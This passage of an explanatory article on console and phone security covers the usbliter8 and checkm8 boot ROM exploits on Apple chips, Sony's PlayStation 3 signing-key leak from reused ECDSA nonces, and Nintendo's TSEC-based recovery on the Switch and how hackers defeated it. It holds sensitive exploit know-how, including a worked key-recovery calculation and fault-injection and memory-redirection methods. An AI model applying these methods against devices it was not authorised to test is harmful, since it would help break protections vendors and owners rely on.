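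The affected chips are also in iPads, Apple TVs and Apple Watches. Privacy Guides' *Unpatchable Exploit Found Apple's A12 and A13 Chips* (2026) lists the A12 devices as the iPhone XR, XS and XS Max, the third-generation iPad Air, the fifth-generation iPad mini, the eighth-generation iPad and the second-generation Apple TV 4K. The related S4 and S5 chips are in the Apple Watch Series 4 and 5 and the first Apple Watch SE. The A12X and A12Z, two variants of the A12, also have the flaw, but the published exploit does not support them.

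### What pointer authentication changed

On the A12, an attacker can easily turn a misplaced write into full control. The buffer comes shortly after the USB task's stack in memory, and the write position moves backwards, so it soon reaches a saved return address. The attacker replaces that address, and the processor jumps to the attacker's code when it next resumes the task.

The A13's boot ROM protects these return addresses with pointer authentication. Before storing an address, the processor uses a secret key to compute a short cryptographic signature for it, which it checks before using the address again. An attacker can overwrite the address but can't compute a valid signature for the new one, so the processor detects the change. Unlike a stack canary, which only detects changes to the memory around an address, pointer authentication checks the address itself.

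Paradigm Shift found that the boot ROM seemed to sign only the return addresses on the stack. The controller could also overwrite other data that affects what the processor does. The researchers changed some data that the boot ROM uses when it shuts down its USB hardware, which caused its clean-up code to make a few small changes elsewhere. They also had to avoid a checksum that detects damage to the boot ROM's memory records, and to time their writes so that they didn't crash the task receiving the packets. Finally, as iClarified (2026) reports, they replaced the pointer to the routine that handles interrupts, which are signals that make a processor pause its current work to deal with something else.

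All this made the exploit much harder to develop for the A13 than for the A12, but it makes little difference to someone who downloads the finished version. Pointer authentication might have stopped the attack if the boot ROM had signed every pointer that mattered, though an attacker who can write almost anywhere in memory has many other targets. Correct DART settings would have been better protection because they would have blocked the writes themselves.

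### How the two exploits compare

Paradigm Shift's project page, *usbliter8*, lists a running time of 0.7 to 1.2 seconds for the exploit, while axi0mX gives none for checkm8. Paradigm Shift's developers warn that even unrelated changes to their code can upset the timing and make the exploit fail more often.

usbliter8 needs more equipment. An ordinary USB controller can't send such malformed packets, so the attacker needs a small microcontroller board of the kind that Raspberry Pi makes for hobbyists. The board's own USB controller can't send them either, and its software has to produce the electrical signals on the wires directly. Once the exploit has run, the user unplugs the phone from the board and connects it to a normal computer. This is an inconvenience, but a small one for anyone who already has the phone in their hands, as both exploits require. checkm8 also needs a microcontroller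 on one chip, the A5.

Elcomsoft, which sells tools for extracting data from phones, compared usbliter8 with checkm8 in *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (Elcomsoft, 2026), dated 15 July. It found that usbliter8, as first published, allowed much less than checkm8 after compromising the boot ROM. The exploit could switch the phone into debugging mode, but that mode needs special hardware and software, and Elcomsoft knew of no publicly available software for it, at least on the A13. The exploit could also start a modified iBoot, but only after the user had decrypted the file and removed it from Apple's usual container, which made the file incompatible with the standard restore tools.

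Elcomsoft then wrote and published its own version for the A12. The table shows what each version offers over a normal USB connection once the exploit has run.

| | checkm8 | usbliter8 as published | Elcomsoft's version (A12 only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run chosen routines in the boot ROM | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read and write memory | Yes | No | Yes |
| Decrypt firmware with the chip's group key | Yes | No | Yes |
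| Load unsigned software in Apple's normal format | Yes, after a further patch | No | Yes, after a further patch |

The original limits therefore came from what Paradigm Shift had chosen to build, not from the flaw. Elcomsoft removed them on the A12 in less than a month. It had a commercial reason to work quickly, and says it published the changes so that other developers would adopt its version as the standard. When Elcomsoft wrote, the same abilities were not yet available on the A13, A12X, A12Z or watch chips, but nothing in its account suggests that this gap is permanent.

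The two releases also differed in how much warning Apple had. Paradigm Shift told Apple's product security team before publishing and coordinated the release date with them, according to 9to5Mac's *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*. The firm published complete working code with its write-up. It says it wanted to document the real effects of this kind of hardware flaw and show that even recent boot ROMs can have such flaws.

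### Does it survive a restart?

Reports on the day of publication disagreed about how long the handler that usbliter8 installs stays active. MacRumors wrote that it "survives a device restart" (*Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit*, 2026), but iClarified wrote that it lasts only until someone reboots the device.

iClarified is right. Paradigm Shift's own project page describes usbliter8 as a tethered exploit. The handler is a small program in working memory, like the one that checkm8 installs, and it replaces the boot ROM's normal handling of USB requests for as long as the chip keeps running. The next restart begins with Apple's unchanged code. The handler does survive when the user moves the cable from the microcontroller board to a computer, and this may be where the confusion came from.

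Files saved to the phone's storage during a session can remain after a restart, and checkra1n lets users install software this way. But an unsigned iBoot still won't start without the exploit.

The checkm8 and usbliter8 exploits both depend on USB packets that only another device can send, so an iPhone that starts up with nothing plugged in never receives them. axi0mX's earlier exploit for the iPhone 3GS, alloc8, was untethered and did not have this limit.

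## How did Sony give away the PlayStation 3's signing keys?

Sony's mistake was in the software it used on its own computers to sign PlayStation 3 code, whereas the Switch and iPhone flaws were inside the devices. The software reused a secret number that has to be new for every signature, so anyone with two signatures made with the same private key could calculate that key. fail0verflow, the group that later released ShofEL2 for the Switch, announced this on 29 December 2010 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Berlin. Sony had by then sold more than 35 million of the consoles, according to the programme entry, *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and sven, 2010).

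### One equation too many

Sony signed its code with ECDSA, a common signature scheme based on elliptic curves. The signer has a private key, d. To sign a file, the signer computes the file's hash, z, and picks a secret number, k, called the nonce. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s.

The first number, r, depends only on k. The signer multiplies a fixed, public point on the curve by k and takes the x-coordinate of the result. Nobody knows a practical way to get from r back to k. The second number comes from ordinary arithmetic:

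s = (z + r·d) / k mod n

Here n is a large, publicly known prime number, and "mod n" means taking the remainder after dividing by n. Dividing by k means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives 1 mod n when multiplied by k.

Someone who reads a signature knows z, r, s and n, but not d or k. One equation with two unknowns isn't enough, because for nearly any k there is a d that fits. A second signature normally doesn't help, because it brings a second equation and also a new nonce. But if the signer uses the same k again, r is also the same, and there are now two equations for the same two unknowns. Subtracting one from the other removes the term r·d, which leaves:

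k = (z<sub>1</sub> − z<sub>2</sub>) / (s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>2</sub>) mod n

d = (s<sub>1</sub>·k − z<sub>1</sub>) / r mod n

The attacker never has to solve the hard elliptic-curve problem. The repeated r also reveals the mistake to anyone who compares two signatures.

### A worked example

A real n has dozens of digits, but the algebra works the same way with small numbers. Take n = 101, a private key d = 37, a nonce k = 19 and r = 45. (These values only illustrate the algebra and do not come from a real curve.)

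The signer first computes r·d = 45 × 37 = 1665, which leaves a remainder of 49. Dividing by 19 is the same as multiplying by 16, because 19 × 16 = 304, which is 1 more than 3 × 101. The signer then signs two files with the same nonce:

- For a file with hash 10, s<sub>1</sub> = (10 + 49) × 16 = 944, which leaves 35.
- For a file with hash 30, s<sub>2</sub> = (30 + 49) × 16 = 1264, which leaves 52.

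The attacker sees only the hashes, 10 and 30, and the signatures, (45, 35) and (45, 52). The first formula gives k = (10 − 30) / (35 − 52) = 20/17. Modulo 101, dividing by 17 is the same as multiplying by 6, so k = 120 mod 101 = 19. The second formula gives d = (35 × 19 − 10) / 45 = 655/45. Since 655 mod 101 = 49 and dividing by 45 is the same as multiplying by 9, d = 441 mod 101 = 37.

The attacker can now sign anything. For a new file with hash 50, the calculation is (50 + 49) × 16 = 1584, which leaves a remainder of 69. The signature is (45, 69), the same one the real signer would have produced with that nonce.

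According to marcan, one of the speakers, the calculation takes milliseconds with real numbers. He said this in a comment on the technology site Slashdot, under samzenpus (2010), *Playstation 3 Code Signing Cracked For Good*.

### Why the mistake was easy to make

Bernstein (2026), in *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs*, points out that the cryptographer Taher ElGamal explained in 1985 why each signature needs a fresh random nonce. According to BBC News' *iPhone hacker publishes secret Sony PlayStation 3 key*, fail0verflow said that Sony had written its own signing software, which used a constant instead.

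Grieu (2010), *Alleged recovery of PS3 ECDSA private key from signatures*, a discussion among cryptographers, quotes a finding that each key seemed to have its own nonce. The nonces followed no pattern, but each stayed the same across different versions of the same program, so the joke that Sony had picked one number and used it everywhere was not quite right. Sony's programmers may have generated a proper random number along with each key and then treated it as part of the key.

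The official documents may not have helped them. In *What has gone wrong with RNGs in practice* (2013), a mailing-list discussion, Nick Mathewson questions how well an early standard for this kind of signature would explain the requirement to a programmer in a hurry.

Ordinary testing wouldn't have caught the mistake either. A signature with a repeated nonce is still valid, so a developer who signs a file and checks the result sees nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, the developer would have to sign two different files and notice that both signatures have the same r.

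In Grieu's discussion, Peter Gutmann calls ECDSA and its older relative DSA "extremely brittle" compared with RSA, another common signature scheme. ImperialViolet (2013), a cryptography blog, gives the example of Debian, a version of Linux that for a time generated bad random numbers. Anyone who signed something with a DSA key on an affected machine exposed the private key. The blog adds that even a few leaked bits of each nonce are enough to recover the key if the attacker has many signatures.

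### Calculating the nonce from the message

Signers can prevent the error by calculating k instead of choosing it at random. *Deterministic Usage of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (Pornin, 2013), also known as RFC 6979, sets out a standard method, in which the signer uses a keyed hash function to calculate k from the private key and the hash of the message. Nobody without the private key can predict the result, and two different messages will in practice never get the same nonce. In the example above, the files with hashes 10 and 30 would have had different nonces, leaving the attacker with two equations and three unknowns. Signing the same file twice produces identical signatures, so the second gives the attacker nothing new.

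Devices that check such signatures don't need any changes, so Sony could have adopted this method without modifying any consoles, although the standard came out more than two years after the talk. A fresh random number for each signature would have been just as effective, and Sony could have used one from the start.

A deterministic method is also easier to test. The same key and message always give the same signature, so a developer can check for mistakes by comparing the output with a published correct answer. Bernstein describes one possible mistake, hashing the secret key without the message, which would make the nonce constant again. He built this bug into software for ML-DSA, a newer signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The faulty software worked normally with correct software and passed typical tests, but he could recover a usable key from a few signatures in about a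 second on a laptop.

Deterministic signing is vulnerable to fault injection. If an attacker disturbs the computer while it signs the same message a second time, it may produce a faulty signature with the same nonce, and the attacker can then calculate the key from the two signatures. *Hedged ECDSA and EdDSA Signatures* (2024), a draft from the IETF, the internet standards body, notes that NIST warns of such attacks but still considers deterministic ECDSA a possible choice for devices without good randomness. A "hedged" signer mixes fresh randomness with the key and the message, so the nonce stays safe even if the random number generator fails. The IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) recommends hedging in all environments. Bernstein objects that developers are less likely to test software thoroughly when its output changes every time.

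This dispute would hardly have mattered to Sony, because either method would have protected its keys. A console maker signs software on machines it controls, where an outsider has little chance of causing a fault.

### How fail0verflow got to the signatures

Sony encrypted the PlayStation 3's software as well as signing it, and the encryption had hidden the mistake. To calculate the keys, fail0verflow first had to decrypt some signatures.

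The console's Cell processor has one main core and eight smaller ones. A smaller core can run in "isolation mode", in which the hardware verifies a program, starts it and closes off its memory so that even the operating system can't read it. Sony used this mode for its loaders, the small programs that decrypt and check each later stage. The main core runs a hypervisor (lv1), which controls the hardware. The kernel (lv2) sits beneath the hypervisor and runs the games.

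Attackers already had a way into the kernel through PS Jailbreak, a USB device that went on sale in the summer of 2010 and exploited a kernel bug to let people play copied games. Chaos Communication Congress' *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), a transcript of the talk that became an exhibit in a lawsuit against Sony, describes how the group could then use kernel access to make the isolated core decrypt almost any program. The core did not check where the requests came from. The group could get Sony's code this way, but not the keys.

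The attackers got the decryption keys through a bug in lv2ldr, the loader that checks the kernel. The loader reads a list of programs that Sony has revoked, and it has to copy that list into its own protected memory before checking the list's signature. It took the list's length from the list itself without checking it. A false length made the copy overwrite the loader's own code, so the isolated core ran the attackers' program and exposed its keys. The Switch's boot ROM had much the same bug, since it also used a length received from outside without checking it.

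With the decrypted signatures, the group could calculate private keys for the kernel, revocation lists, some configuration files and packages (the format for installing software). One speaker said they also had the hypervisor's key, but another corrected him on stage. They didn't have the key for games either. In both cases they still lacked the decrypted code of the relevant loader, although they pointed out that everything they needed was inside the console.

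The group gave no proof during the talk. Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail?* called the demonstration video that followed "a bit underwhelming", but other evidence soon followed.

### George Hotz publishes the root key

George Hotz, an American hacker known for unlocking the iPhone, went further within days. Engadget's *Hacker GeoHot claims release of PS3 root key* (3 January 2011) reported that he had published the key for metldr, the loader that checks all the other loaders. According to The Escapist, he thanked fail0verflow for help with the "asymmetric" part of the key and offered a "Hello World" program as proof. The asymmetric part is the private signing key. A forger also needs the encryption key, because software for the console must be both encrypted and signed.

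BBC News described the number as the key that signs all games and software. In fact, metldr checks only loaders, but someone who can sign a loader can make one that accepts any game.

fail0verflow had published its method and withheld the keys, while Hotz published a key and withheld his method for extracting it. He told BBC News that he hated that it enabled piracy and that publishing it was "more academic than anything else". The group disagreed with his decision, because it expected the key to make piracy easier without achieving anything useful. Its own restraint had limits, though. It had told everyone what was wrong with the signatures and had promised to release tools, so other people could probably have calculated the same keys before long. Hotz also suggested that console makers who wanted secure systems should contact him. Sony sued him instead, and PlayStation Blog's *Settlement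 in George Hotz Case* (2011) announced the end of the case that April.

### Did the console really hold for four years?

The PlayStation 3 went on sale in November 2006, so its defenders could say that its security had lasted four years. GamesIndustry.biz's *Deep Insecurity* called this "an excellent record", even after the keys had become public.

The speakers had expected this argument. Michael Steil, a guest from outside the group, presented a table of how long various devices had lasted before being hacked. The slides for *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) list 11 days for the iPhone, one month for the Wii, four months for the first Xbox and 12 months for the Xbox 360. Steil argued that people broke nearly all of these devices to run Linux or their own programs, and that piracy followed as a side effect. The PlayStation 3 came with OtherOS, a feature that let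 owners install Linux, so the people best able to break the console had little reason to try. Steil therefore counted from when Sony closed the system, and by that count it lasted 12 months, about as long as the Xbox 360.

Sony removed OtherOS in two steps. It first left the feature out of the PS3 Slim, a cheaper model, saying that it wanted to save money. fail0verflow later found that Linux ran on the Slim without major changes. In January 2010 Hotz announced that he had broken into the hypervisor by using OtherOS and electrically disturbing the console's memory. Sony responded with an update that removed OtherOS from the older consoles too. Readers commenting on Schneier on Security's *Sony PS3 Security Broken* (2011) date this update to 1 April 2010 and note that owners who refused it could no longer play online or run new games.

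After that, the console "became a valid target", pytey, a member of the group, told BBC News. On Slashdot, marcan wrote that he had yet to meet anyone who had been actively trying to hack the console before Sony dropped Linux and later achieved anything notable.

Another Slashdot reader rejected this explanation. Linux on the console had no access to fast 3D graphics, which hobbyists wanted, and pirates had a motive from the first day. The reader thought the console lasted because its outer defences were good. The speakers' history gives this some support, since they mention that Sony patched an early exploit that opened up the 3D graphics. Steil himself warned that correlation isn't causation, and he had only one recent console with official Linux support as evidence.

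The removal of Linux clearly motivated the people who found the flaw. It is harder to say whether the console would have lasted much longer with Linux. But the fact that it lasted four years is poor evidence that the signatures were secure, because Sony had used the same nonces in version after version. Encryption hid them until fail0verflow got past it, and calculating the signing keys then took only school algebra.

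### The console's check still worked

Forged PlayStation 3 software passed the signature check, whereas the boot ROM exploits had to get around one. marcan called the console's code for verifying signatures "perfectly fine", and the speakers called their own signatures "indistinguishable" from Sony's.

Sony therefore had no faulty check to patch. It could correct its signing software immediately, and marcan agreed that nobody could calculate new keys if Sony used them properly. But the old keys remained exposed, because two signatures were enough to calculate a key and the flawed signatures were already on every console.

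### Which keys could an update replace?

Each loader contains the public key for the software it checks, so Sony could change a key only by changing the loader. The table combines the group's slides with the *Boot Order* page on PSDevWiki, which console hackers maintain.

| Loader | What it checks and starts | Can an update replace it? | Can Sony revoke old versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bootldr | lv0, the first updatable stage | No | No |
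| metldr | All the loaders below | No | No |
| lv1ldr | The hypervisor | Yes | No |
| lv2ldr | The kernel | Yes | No |
| appldr | Games | Yes | Yes |

The factory encrypts bootldr and metldr with a key unique to each console. Sony can change these loaders only in new hardware, so the public keys inside them are as permanent as a boot ROM. Hotz had published the private key that matches the public key in metldr, so every console already sold contained a loader that would accept his signature.

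Sony could release a new lv2ldr with a new key for the kernel. But metldr would still accept the old lv2ldr, which Sony had no way to revoke, and the old lv2ldr would accept a forged kernel. Anyone who could reinstall the old loader could therefore undo the fix.

The revocation that the console did support was weak. The console read its early boot stages from storage once to run them and again to check them, so an attacker with hardware attached to the storage chip could supply an old version the first time and the current one the second. The same method could restore an old revocation list. For this reason, marcan expected new keys to help Sony little.

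Nobody had yet published a key for bootldr, so it was the one fixed stage that Sony could still build on. Sony did so with firmware 3.60, which moved the other loaders inside lv0, and this worked until the lv0 keys came out in 2012, as GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus* reported. In January 2011, pytey told BBC News that Sony could fix the problem only with new hardware, while Sony, quoted by OSNews (2011), promised to "fix the issues through network updates".

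## Can an update restore trust on devices already sold?

An update cannot rewrite a boot ROM or make a leaked key secret again, but it can limit how far an attacker gets. Sony tried to do this for the PlayStation 3, promising a fix over the network. Cisco and Nintendo tried it in response to a boot ROM flaw in the Switch's Tegra chip. Cisco, which used the same chip in video-conferencing equipment, switched off the recovery mode that contains the flaw. Nintendo left recovery mode unchanged and moved the console's security to TSEC, a separate security processor in the chip.

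### Cisco switches off recovery mode

In an advisory dated 20 June 2018, eight weeks after the flaw became public, Cisco (2018) listed four affected meeting-room product lines: the Webex Room Kit, Room Kit Plus, Room 55 and Room 70. Cisco's update permanently disables RCM on them. The copying error is still in the chip, but an attacker with a cable can no longer reach the code that contains it. Reinstalling older software doesn't re-enable RCM.

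The advisory doesn't explain how the update does this. An ordinary software setting wouldn't be enough, because the boot ROM checks whether to enter RCM before it runs any of the vendor's software. Cisco therefore probably burned a fuse. Whether a vendor can still do that depends on whether it burned NVIDIA's production fuse at the factory. Burning that fuse leaves little more than the small reserved group of fuses writable. If Cisco never burned it in its room systems, an update could still burn the others.

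This explanation isn't certain. With the fuses open, Cisco could also have burned in a correction for the bug and kept RCM. It may have preferred the simpler change, or the setting that disables RCM may be in the reserved group. If it is, Nintendo could have used it too, but Temkin suggested nothing of the kind. Cisco's remedy was probably not available to Nintendo, whose consoles left the factory with the production fuse burned. According to switch.hacks.guide, a guide to installing modified firmware, Nintendo could correct a console after sale only if the owner sent it in for repair.

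Nintendo may not have wanted to disable RCM anyway. According to the same guide, RCM still works on corrected consoles, so Nintendo kept it even where it could fix the bug. Recovery mode is useful because a failed update cannot damage it. The media box that Lu revived through RCM would no longer start after he installed a hardware settings file meant for an older boot loader. He had soldered wires to its circuit board to get a text console, but he could not recover the box that way. A vendor that disables RCM also prevents its own repair staff from using it.

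Cisco's customers also had more reason than Nintendo's to install a fix. A business with a Cisco system in its meeting room wants to protect it from a visitor with a cable. Cisco could also push the update to the units it managed through its cloud service, which received it the next time they were switched on and online. The people most likely to attack a Switch are its owners, who could have refused an update that disabled RCM.

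Cisco's fix blocks one attack route and leaves the rest of the boot ROM unchanged. For example, it doesn't address the separate bug in the code that wakes the chip from sleep, because that bug doesn't involve RCM.

### Nintendo's spare keys were no longer enough

Nintendo had planned for the loss of keys. Switchbrew's *Cryptosystem* describes 32 encrypted packages of keys, called keyblobs, that the factory wrote into each console's storage. Nintendo could switch to a new keyblob with a firmware update, and it withheld the constant needed to open each one until that update. Someone who broke into one version of the boot loader would therefore have to break in again after the next change of keys. By firmware 6.1.0, Nintendo had used six of the 32.

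To open a package, the console needed that constant and two keys of its own: the SBK in its fuses and a key that TSEC generated. By 2018, hackers could extract both keys. They could then open each new package as soon as Nintendo published its constant, and the contents were the same on every console. The 26 packages Nintendo had not yet used could not keep hackers out.

The key from TSEC had been easy to get. hexkyz and SciresM explain in *Je Ne Sais Quoi* (2021) that NVIDIA built TSEC mainly to manage HDCP, the copy protection on video cables. On the Switch, TSEC also generated a key unique to each console, but put it where the boot processor could read it. Hackers could run Nintendo's TSEC program and copy the key without understanding how TSEC worked. vbe0201 recalls in *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret* that hardly anyone was interested in studying it.

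TSEC still held secrets that nobody had extracted. According to plutooo, it was also useful because it had its own protected memory and its own check on the code it ran, and could write to the memory of the boot processor that hackers had taken over.

### How firmware 6.2.0 took back control

Nintendo released firmware 6.2.0 on 19 November 2018. According to Switchbrew's *6.2.0*, the official list of changes mentioned only "general system stability improvements". In fact, the console now started in a new way:

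1. The boot ROM runs on the small boot processor and starts the first boot loader. An attacker may already be in control here.
2. The boot processor loads Nintendo's new program into TSEC. TSEC's own ROM checks the signatures on its protected parts, which only NVIDIA can make, and shuts the rest of the chip out of TSEC's memory while they run.
3. The program checks the chip's clock, memory and power settings for signs of tampering. It then halts the boot processor, which stops anything the attacker was running there.
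4. TSEC verifies the next boot loader and has it decrypted, using secrets that the boot processor has never seen.
5. TSEC sets the boot processor to start at the beginning of that boot loader and lets it run again. It also supplies a new root key, from which the later stages calculate the rest.

An attacker who controls the boot ROM can interfere before step 2, but none of the obvious options helps. If they skip the TSEC program, they never get the new keys and can't decrypt the new firmware. If they change its protected code, the signature check fails. If they run it unmodified, they lose control of the boot processor. Substituting another NVIDIA-signed program also fails, because TSEC can mix the running code's signature into the keys it calculates, so different code produces different keys.

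The later stages of a normal chain of trust rely on the boot ROM's check, but TSEC had its own ROM and keys. It could therefore start a new chain partway through boot, even if an attacker had controlled everything up to that point. plutooo wrote that it "no longer matters" whether somebody has taken over the boot processor.

The update protected only Nintendo's new software, and nearly every part of the system software now used the new keys. Owners could still use the boot ROM flaw to run Linux, their own programs or older Nintendo firmware. The update burned another anti-downgrade fuse, but ReSwitched pointed out that a boot ROM exploit can skip the check that reads those fuses.

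Nintendo therefore had to make owners want the new software. Neowin (2018) reported that the eShop, Nintendo's online store, required the update, and guessed that *Super Smash Bros. Ultimate*, a major game due in less than two weeks, might require it too.

### Four days later

On 23 November, a hacker called motezazer announced on Twitter that he had cracked 6.2.0, and published hashes of two of the new keys as evidence. A hash doesn't reveal the key, but anyone who later obtains the key can check that it matches. According to Neowin, some people had expected it to take weeks to crack the update.

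hexkyz and SciresM later described a method that worked on 6.2.0. They first tried running the TSEC program in an environment they controlled, but it detected that something was wrong and refused to continue. They then found that TSEC reached the rest of the chip through a translation unit, which can redirect a request for one memory address to another. With control of the boot ROM, they could program this unit themselves. They gave TSEC copies of the settings it wanted to inspect, with the values it expected. Its instructions to take over the boot processor also went to copies, so the hackers kept control while TSEC decrypted the boot loader into memory they could read. They added the method to Atmosphère, the modified Switch firmware.

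This attack succeeded because TSEC had to get its information about the rest of the chip through a part that the attacker controlled. The signature check worked, and nobody altered the TSEC program.

Nintendo fixed this a couple of months later in firmware 7.0.0. The TSEC program now made more complicated checks and bypassed the translation unit, which TSEC had always been able to do. hexkyz and SciresM write that this ended the emulation tricks, so they and several others turned to the signed TSEC code itself.

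### Flaws in the signed code

The 6.2.0 program reused two stages from the original program, which only had to generate a key for each console. One stage calculated a check value for the unsigned code that had loaded it and compared that value with a stored one, but did not erase the calculated value afterward. An attacker could read it and use it to make TSEC accept different unsigned code. Switchbrew dates the flaw's publication to 29 April 2018, almost seven months before Nintendo built its new boot process around the same stage.

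Hackers at first found the flaw more funny than useful, but it became useful in combination with a second one. The stage copied the unsigned code into its own memory without checking whether it would fit, and took the code's length from an unsigned table. Attackers could therefore overwrite return addresses and take control in TSEC's most protected mode. Multiple people discovered this second flaw independently, according to Switchbrew. It was essentially the same mistake as in the Switch's RCM code and the PlayStation 3's kernel loader.

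Once inside, the hackers found that TSEC's ROM left behind some of the values it had used to check signatures. They used these values to reconstruct the calculation and found a way to make the ROM accept their own code as signed. They still couldn't get Nintendo's keys this way, because TSEC would calculate different keys for code with a different signature.

To get around this, SciresM and motezazer made TSEC incorrectly decrypt validly signed code and run the resulting gibberish, much as attackers had done on the New 3DS. The genuine signature stayed loaded, so TSEC could calculate Nintendo's keys for them. They discovered this less than 24 hours before Nintendo released 7.0.0, and used it to extract that version's new keys.

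### Why a corrected version would not have helped

Nintendo and NVIDIA could have written and signed a corrected version of the faulty stage, but TSEC would still have accepted the old one. Its ROM checks whether a signature is valid but cannot detect that a newer version exists. According to Switchbrew, only new hardware could revoke the signed code. An attacker who controls the boot ROM chooses what to load into TSEC, and would load the version with the bugs.

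vbe0201 explains that Nintendo couldn't change the stage that generated the console's own key, because changing the code would change its signature and therefore the key. Firmware 6.2.0 still needed the old key for data specific to each console, so it kept that stage unchanged, along with the faulty stage that loaded it. An attacker who loaded those two stages still received the correct key.

New code helped Nintendo in one respect, because each new version of the program that decrypted the boot loader came with new keys that hackers had to find a way to extract. According to hexkyz and SciresM, firmware 8.1.0 fixed every software flaw they knew of in that program. But by then they had broken TSEC's ROM, which no update could change.

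The two had worried that Nintendo would eventually shut them out, so they joined forces to find a flaw it couldn't fix. They could run the ROM but not read it, so they inferred what it did from the traces it left in memory and from the chip's debugging features. This took them 300 to 400 hours in February 2019. They used a timing flaw. The ROM did not wait for earlier memory transfers to finish, so a transfer the attacker had started could alter the ROM's working data during a signature check.

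With enough attempts, they could run their own code with any signature they chose. TSEC would then calculate the same keys for them as for the genuine program, whichever version Nintendo released. They extracted the keys for 8.1.0 this way. Nintendo had used TSEC to recover from an unpatchable boot ROM flaw, but they call the flaw in TSEC itself "unmitigable" and say that it affects every processor in this NVIDIA family with the same cryptographic unit.

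### The root keys

hexkyz and SciresM could make TSEC use its secrets, but plutooo extracted the secrets themselves through fault injection. He didn't need to solder anything. The Switch's processor can ask the power chip for a lower voltage to save energy, and the USB exploit already gave him control of that processor. He lowered the voltage just far enough that the chip kept running but TSEC's encryption gave wrong answers.

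TSEC encrypts with a version of AES, a standard cipher, that scrambles data in ten rounds. If an error occurs in one of the last two rounds, the faulty output contains information about the key. plutooo collected a few thousand faulty outputs and analysed them with a script that Lu had written to extract keys from Sony's PlayStation Vita. He published hashes of the keys to show that he had them.

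One of the keys was NVIDIA's signing key for TSEC code. An iPhone or PlayStation 3 holds only the public key, but TSEC used AES for its signatures too, so the same secret key both makes and verifies them. The chip therefore has to contain the signing key. Because the same signed program runs on every early Switch, a key taken from one console works on all of them.

plutooo wrote that firmware 6.2.0 "would have been the greatest comeback in video game security history" if TSEC had not had so many flaws. His praise for the idea seems fair. The design recovered control from an attacker who had taken over the first code in the chip, but it depended on a processor that NVIDIA had designed for video copy protection and on code that NVIDIA and Nintendo had written for a much smaller task. For users of modified firmware, the lasting effect was small. switch.hacks.guide says that the boot ROM flaw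 will work on all current and future firmware for early consoles, although modified firmware usually needs an update whenever Nintendo releases a new version.

### Sony's recovery lasted longer

Sony was in a weaker position than Nintendo because anyone could now sign software as Sony, but its recovery lasted much longer. Firmware 3.60, released in 2011, changed the keys and hid the loaders inside lv0, which Sony encrypted as well as signed. Good Enough Security's *How the PS3 LV0 key was (probably) hacked* (2012) explains that this helped because, as long as only Sony could read lv0, it could release new security code that attackers would have to break without seeing it.

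According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Sony PS3 hacked again*, firmware 3.60 closed most of the known holes. Owners who wanted to keep running their own software had to stay on older firmware and give up the PlayStation Network, Sony's online service. Sony had "ingeniously" secured the console again, according to The Hacker News' *Sony PlayStation 3 hacked with custom firmware* (2012).

But Sony couldn't reject everything signed with the old keys. Every game sold since 2006 carried one of those signatures, and Sony couldn't re-sign discs it had already sold, so those games would have stopped working on an updated console. Forged programs could carry equally valid signatures. Sony also couldn't accept only software from before the break, because an ECDSA signature doesn't prove when it was made, and a forger can write any date into a file. To tell old games from forgeries, Sony would have needed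 something else, such as a list of every genuine program already released.

Consoles that had not updated still accepted forged loaders. Sony could block them from its online service, but it could not make them install firmware 3.60.

In October 2012, a group calling itself the Three Musketeers published the keys for lv0. SiliconANGLE's *PlayStation 3 Low Level Decryption Codes Leaked, Console Hackers Descend* (2012) reports that the group had discovered the keys some time earlier and kept them private. It released them after learning that a Chinese group, BlueDiskCFW, planned to sell modified firmware based on them. Because of this delay, the leak date is a better measure of how long the public was kept out than of how long Sony's protection held.

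These accounts don't establish how the group got the keys. Good Enough Security reports a suggestion by the hacker Wololo that assumes hackers could already sign lv0 but not encrypt it. They could then have made the console run gibberish, as on the New 3DS and TSEC, and used extra hardware to restart it with different files until one worked. Wololo thought this might take hours or days.

According to The Escapist, the lv0 keys let people decrypt Sony's new firmware on a PC and repackage it with the old 3.55 keys, so that it would run on consoles that were already hacked. Those owners no longer had to choose between their own software and Sony's latest features. A modified firmware that could log in to the PlayStation Network had appeared a few days earlier, and the lv0 keys also let hackers read any changes Sony made to keep such firmware out.

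Reports disagree about what had leaked. Most describe keys for decrypting lv0, but MajorGeeks' *Alleged "final hack" of PlayStation 3 surfaces* (2012) describes a private key that could sign altered versions of it, and says that only some models were affected. These accounts could both be true if Sony had signed earlier versions of lv0 with its faulty software, because anyone who could decrypt two of those versions could have calculated the private key from their signatures.

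Sony's fix probably outlasted Nintendo's because PlayStation 3 hackers started with less access. Switch hackers could use the boot ROM flaw on any early console, whatever its firmware, so they could start experimenting with 6.2.0 on the day it came out. PlayStation 3 hackers could forge signatures and control consoles with old firmware, but they had no publicly known way to run code before lv0.

### What a vendor needs in order to recover

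Cisco could make the flaw unreachable before an attacker arrived, so it didn't need new keys or another processor. If an attacker can still reach the flaw, the vendor needs a second root of trust that the attacker hasn't broken and that is independent of the first. TSEC was only partly independent, because it had its own memory and ROM but shared a translation unit and a power supply with processors that attackers controlled. The first known attack on 6.2.0 used the translation unit, and plutooo's extraction of the root keys used the power supply.

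A second root of trust also needs a lot of power over the rest of the system to take back control, which makes it a more attractive target. According to Switchbrew, TSEC could access the memory that held the Switch's kernel until Nintendo removed that access in firmware 8.0.0. Before then, someone who had taken over the console's graphics service and TSEC could probably have used this access to attack the kernel of a running console.

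The vendor must also be able to revoke old signed code, and the second root must enforce the revocation itself. On the Switch, a boot ROM exploit could skip the anti-downgrade check, and TSEC's ROM had no comparable check. Revocation is also difficult when something valuable depends on the old code. Sony had a library of games that depended on it, and Nintendo had a key that only the old TSEC code could produce. Cisco avoided the problem by making a hardware change that older software couldn't undo.

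Finally, the owner has to install the update. Sony and Nintendo could offer online services and new games in return. This persuades owners who want those things, but not those who keep a console offline or own a second one for playing online.

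## What stays protected once an iPhone's boot ROM has fallen?

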